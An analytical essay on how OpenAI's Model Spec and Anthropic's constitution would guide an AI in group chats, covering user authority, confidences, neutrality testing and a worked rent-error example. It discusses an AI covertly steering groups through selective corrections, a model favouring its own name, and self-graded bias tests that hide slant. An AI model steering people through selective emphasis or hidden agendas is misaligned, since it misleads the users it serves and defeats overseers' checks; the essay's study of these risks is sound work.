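OpenAI's agenda rule gives ChatGPT little guidance on when to speak in a group chat. OpenAI treats refusing to engage as a form of steering, which makes sense when someone has just asked a question. But in a chat among four friends, most messages aren't addressed to the AI, and it is usually polite for it to stay silent.

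Disagreement between users is a bigger difficulty. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI tells the model to drop an instruction when a later message at the same level contradicts it. This is obviously right with one user, because the later message shows that he has changed his mind. But suppose Ann asks ChatGPT to compare three holiday cottages by price, and Ben tells it to leave price out. If both are users, they have the same authority, so Ben's instruction replaces Ann's, and if Ann repeats hers, it replaces Ben's. Whether the comparison includes price then depends on who typed last, even though neither of them has changed their mind.

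In the message format OpenAI describes, each message has a field for its role, such as developer or user, but none for which user wrote it. An app can put Ann's and Ben's names in the text, and a model will probably follow who is who. But authority depends on the role, so Ann and Ben have equal authority as users. The developer can give one of them more, for example by instructing the model that only the chair may change the agenda, though the members might not know about the instruction.

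Requests for one-sided material cause a different problem. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new version keeps objectivity as one of its firmer defaults. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. This protects a lone user from flattery. In a group, though, if Ann explicitly asks for the case for the most expensive cottage, ChatGPT can write it, and Ben and Cleo will receive a one-sided argument they didn't request.

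ChatGPT can easily fix this by beginning with "Ann asked for the case for this one", so that Ben and Cleo know what they are reading. The new Spec includes a similar example. According to Infobae, a model helping someone compare job offers may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes that assumption visible and lets the person correct it. Doing the same would also help a group, unless the assumption is something one member told the AI in confidence.

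OpenAI has considered how ChatGPT should handle confidences. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who told ChatGPT in another conversation that she is pregnant and now wants it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. The message should mention only dietary restrictions. In another example, the model writes a birthday invitation for Leo, who recently stopped drinking. It suggests ramen and mini-golf without mentioning why there is no bar.

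Leo's friends can't see the fact that shaped their plan, and if one of them asks why nobody suggested a pub, the model can't give the real reason. This doesn't matter for a birthday, but if the group were choosing a supplier, the same discretion could hide a reason that the others needed to know. The new Spec also forbids the hidden use of political information. Users who have said they are committed Democrats should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court ruling, unless they explicitly ask for a partisan view.

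When a ChatGPT conversation is too long for the model to process, the software shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts. OpenAI warns that the user may not know which parts the model still has. In a channel that has been running for months, an objection Cleo raised in March could be cut while Ben's enthusiasm from last week remains. A summary of "where the team stands" would then be slanted towards whoever spoke most recently, even though the model had reported everything it was given.

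OpenAI's October 2025 rules give no authority by default to text from tools, quotations or the model's own earlier messages, so ChatGPT should treat another company's agent in the channel as a source of information and not obey it. This is a sensible protection against agents that recruit each other. But OpenAI also describes the user role as partly a catch-all for data that a developer wants to give the model. If an app passes on another agent's post as an ordinary user message, that agent could gain the same authority as Ann.

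### Rules and character

thezvi describes OpenAI's Spec as principles and rules of action, and says Claude's constitution emphasizes character and virtue. In that approach, a model should have good values and enough restraint not to impose them on people. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* likens OpenAI's October revision to Anthropic's approach, but thezvi thinks the contrast widened, if anything. OpenAI removed sections on loving humanity and being curious, and described the change as deleting style guidance. He objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style.

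The best argument for telling a model to have no agenda is that a model with one would bring the same convictions to thousands of meetings, where they wouldn't cancel out as different people's do. That is a problem even if the conviction is mild and decent, such as that organisations should spend more on animal welfare, because no voter or shareholder chose it. A rule also makes a model more predictable, which is the reason OpenAI gives for writing down specific defaults instead of having the model work everything out from general principles during a conversation. A group can read the rule before it lets the AI in, and can point to it if the AI breaks it.

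The argument for relying on character is that rules can't anticipate every case, and group chats often produce cases that no rule covers. An AI has to judge whether a mistake is worth interrupting for, whether a quiet member wants to be asked, and whether a third reminder would be help or nagging. "Have no agenda" can't settle these questions, because an AI with no preference about how the meeting goes would have no reason even to warn the group about a fire. A person of good character knows when to speak and when to drop the subject, usually without being able to state a rule for it.

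OpenAI has moved some way towards this argument. In a passage of the new Spec that thezvi reproduces, OpenAI warns that a model which follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users didn't fully anticipate. It also warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines that person's agency. The model should bring up information and consequences that the user may have overlooked, then leave the decision to the user.

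That is close to how a restrained colleague would behave, so in everyday group work the two approaches probably differ less in practice than in wording. Rules seem better at preventing campaigns, because a ban on selective emphasis applies even when the model is convinced that it is right, while character seems better at timing. The greatest danger of relying on character is that a sincerely mistaken model will believe that restraint would be a moral failure. With rules, the greatest danger is that a model will follow them while doing something that people would have rejected if they had thought of it.

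thezvi also complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The Democrat who asks about the Supreme Court is a fair instance, since hardly anyone would defend slanting the news for her in secret. Two members of one group who ask for incompatible summaries would make a more useful example.

A published standard is also only a statement of intent. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) calls the Spec partly a target and doesn't claim that the company's models already comply. In October, according to CNA, OpenAI repeated that current models don't fully reflect the new text. The same caution applies to Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out before the January constitution, slightly favoured poems that carried its own name, and no document can show whether later models still do this.

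### Companies that grade their own neutrality

OpenAI and Anthropic each tested their own models for political even-handedness in late 2025. Politics is a natural place to start because people on both sides are quick to complain, but political even-handedness is harder to test than it seems.

OpenAI's Model Spec includes a simple version of a fair test. A user asks the model to score a proof of Pythagoras's theorem by a student called Mike, then submits the same proof from a student called Maria. Both should get a 5, and OpenAI counts a 4.5 for Maria as a violation, even though neither score would look wrong on its own.

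Testers also need to compare political answers in pairs, particularly when users ask for one side. The Spec allows someone to request an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys. That argument should be one-sided, so a tester can't tell from it alone whether the model is biased. The tester also has to request the argument against height limits and check whether the model puts in as much effort.

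Suppose a judge scores the arguments from 0 to 10, and the slant on a topic is the left-wing argument's score minus the right-wing one's. These invented results cover four topics:

| Topic | Left-wing argument | Right-wing argument | Slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control | 8 | 6 | +2 |
| Gun laws | 8 | 6 | +2 |
| School choice | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| Trade unions | 6 | 8 | −2 |

The model was slanted on every topic, but its average slant is zero, so a company could truthfully announce that it leans neither way. A town council that asks about rent control gets the +2, and the −2 on trade unions does not offset it for them. For a group with one decision to make, the more relevant figure is the average size of the slant, ignoring its direction, which is 2. Random variation between answers pushes this figure above zero even for a fair model, so the tester would need to repeat each request several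 times and average the scores before taking the difference.

A company that tests its own model chooses the topics, defines balance, and picks the judge, so the results can be skewed even if the company is honest. If it trains a model to its own idea of neutrality and then uses another of its models to grade the answers, the judge is likely to apply the same idea and grade them favorably, much as Gemini graded Gemini models leniently in *DarkBench*. Outside testers could choose the topics and use judges from several companies, and people who hold the opposing views could check a sample of the verdicts.

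Even an excellent result would cover only part of the problem, because a model can be careful about gun laws, where its makers expect scrutiny, without taking the same care over which venue it lists first.

### An error nobody asked about

Ann, Ben and Cleo run an amateur theatre company and need a rehearsal room. Ann has asked the AI in their group chat to take notes, and nobody has asked it to check anything. Ben writes that the room on Mill Street costs £18,000 a year, against £20,000 for the Old Forge, and the others agree to take the cheaper one. But the lease Ben posted earlier gives Mill Street's rent as £1,800 a month, or £21,600 a year, which makes it £1,600 a year more expensive than the Old Forge.

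The AI should point out the discrepancy, because OpenAI wants its models to give people the information they need for an informed decision, and the October 2026 text encourages them to raise consequences that a user has overlooked. The agenda rule, read narrowly, doesn't require the AI to speak. Concealing relevant facts counts as steering only in pursuit of an agenda, and an AI that silently takes notes has none. An AI of good character would still speak up, because these people are about to spend £1,600 a year by mistake.

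The two standards also agree on most of what the message should contain. The AI should give the figure in the lease, show the multiplication, and ask whether Ben's number includes a discount, since he may have agreed one by phone. It shouldn't add that the Old Forge is now the better choice. The group may prefer Mill Street for its parking, and nobody has asked the AI to recommend a venue or to disagree, unlike the assigned dissenter in the Korean experiment. If Ben replies that the landlord lowered the price, the AI should drop the matter.

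With a vote minutes away, a polite public message is better than telling Ben privately first. A private message could save him embarrassment, but if he doesn't see it before the vote, Ann and Cleo will decide based on a figure the AI knew was false.

Suppose instead that Ann had said, "Just take notes, please don't comment." Her instruction is explicit, but Ben and Cleo are also users, and they have neither agreed nor objected to it. In OpenAI's nearest example, a developer wants only metric units and a user asks for a distance in miles. The approved answer gives kilometres and briefly mentions that miles aren't available, because leaving out the conflict would mislead the user. By analogy, the AI could stay quiet and write in the notes that Ben gave the rent as £18,000 a year, while the lease gives it as £1,800 a month. This obeys Ann, but it only helps if somebody reads the notes before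 signing.

The case is harder if Cleo has told the AI in confidence, in a private chat, that her brother owns the Old Forge. Correcting Ben's figure will help her brother, and Ann and Ben would want to know about the connection. Under the October rules on private information, the AI can't tell them. It can still correct the figure, because the lease is in the group chat, and it can privately suggest that Cleo mention her brother. If she refuses, the AI will go on taking notes for a meeting in which one member has a hidden interest. Neither a ban on agendas nor a good character gives it a comfortable option, and a human secretary who had made Cleo the same promise would have the same problem.

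The correction could also be part of a slant. Across many such chats, 100 errors might make Mill Street look better than it is, and another 100 might do the same for the Old Forge. If the AI corrects 90 of the first kind and 60 of the second, every correction is true and helps the group that gets it. But the AI still favours the Old Forge, because it leaves 40 errors in that room's favour uncorrected and only 10 in Mill Street's. OpenAI's ban on selective emphasis would cover this if the model were doing it in pursuit of an aim. Ann, Ben and Cleo couldn't detect the slant because they see only one correction, which is right, but replaying the chat many times with the rooms' names swapped would reveal it.
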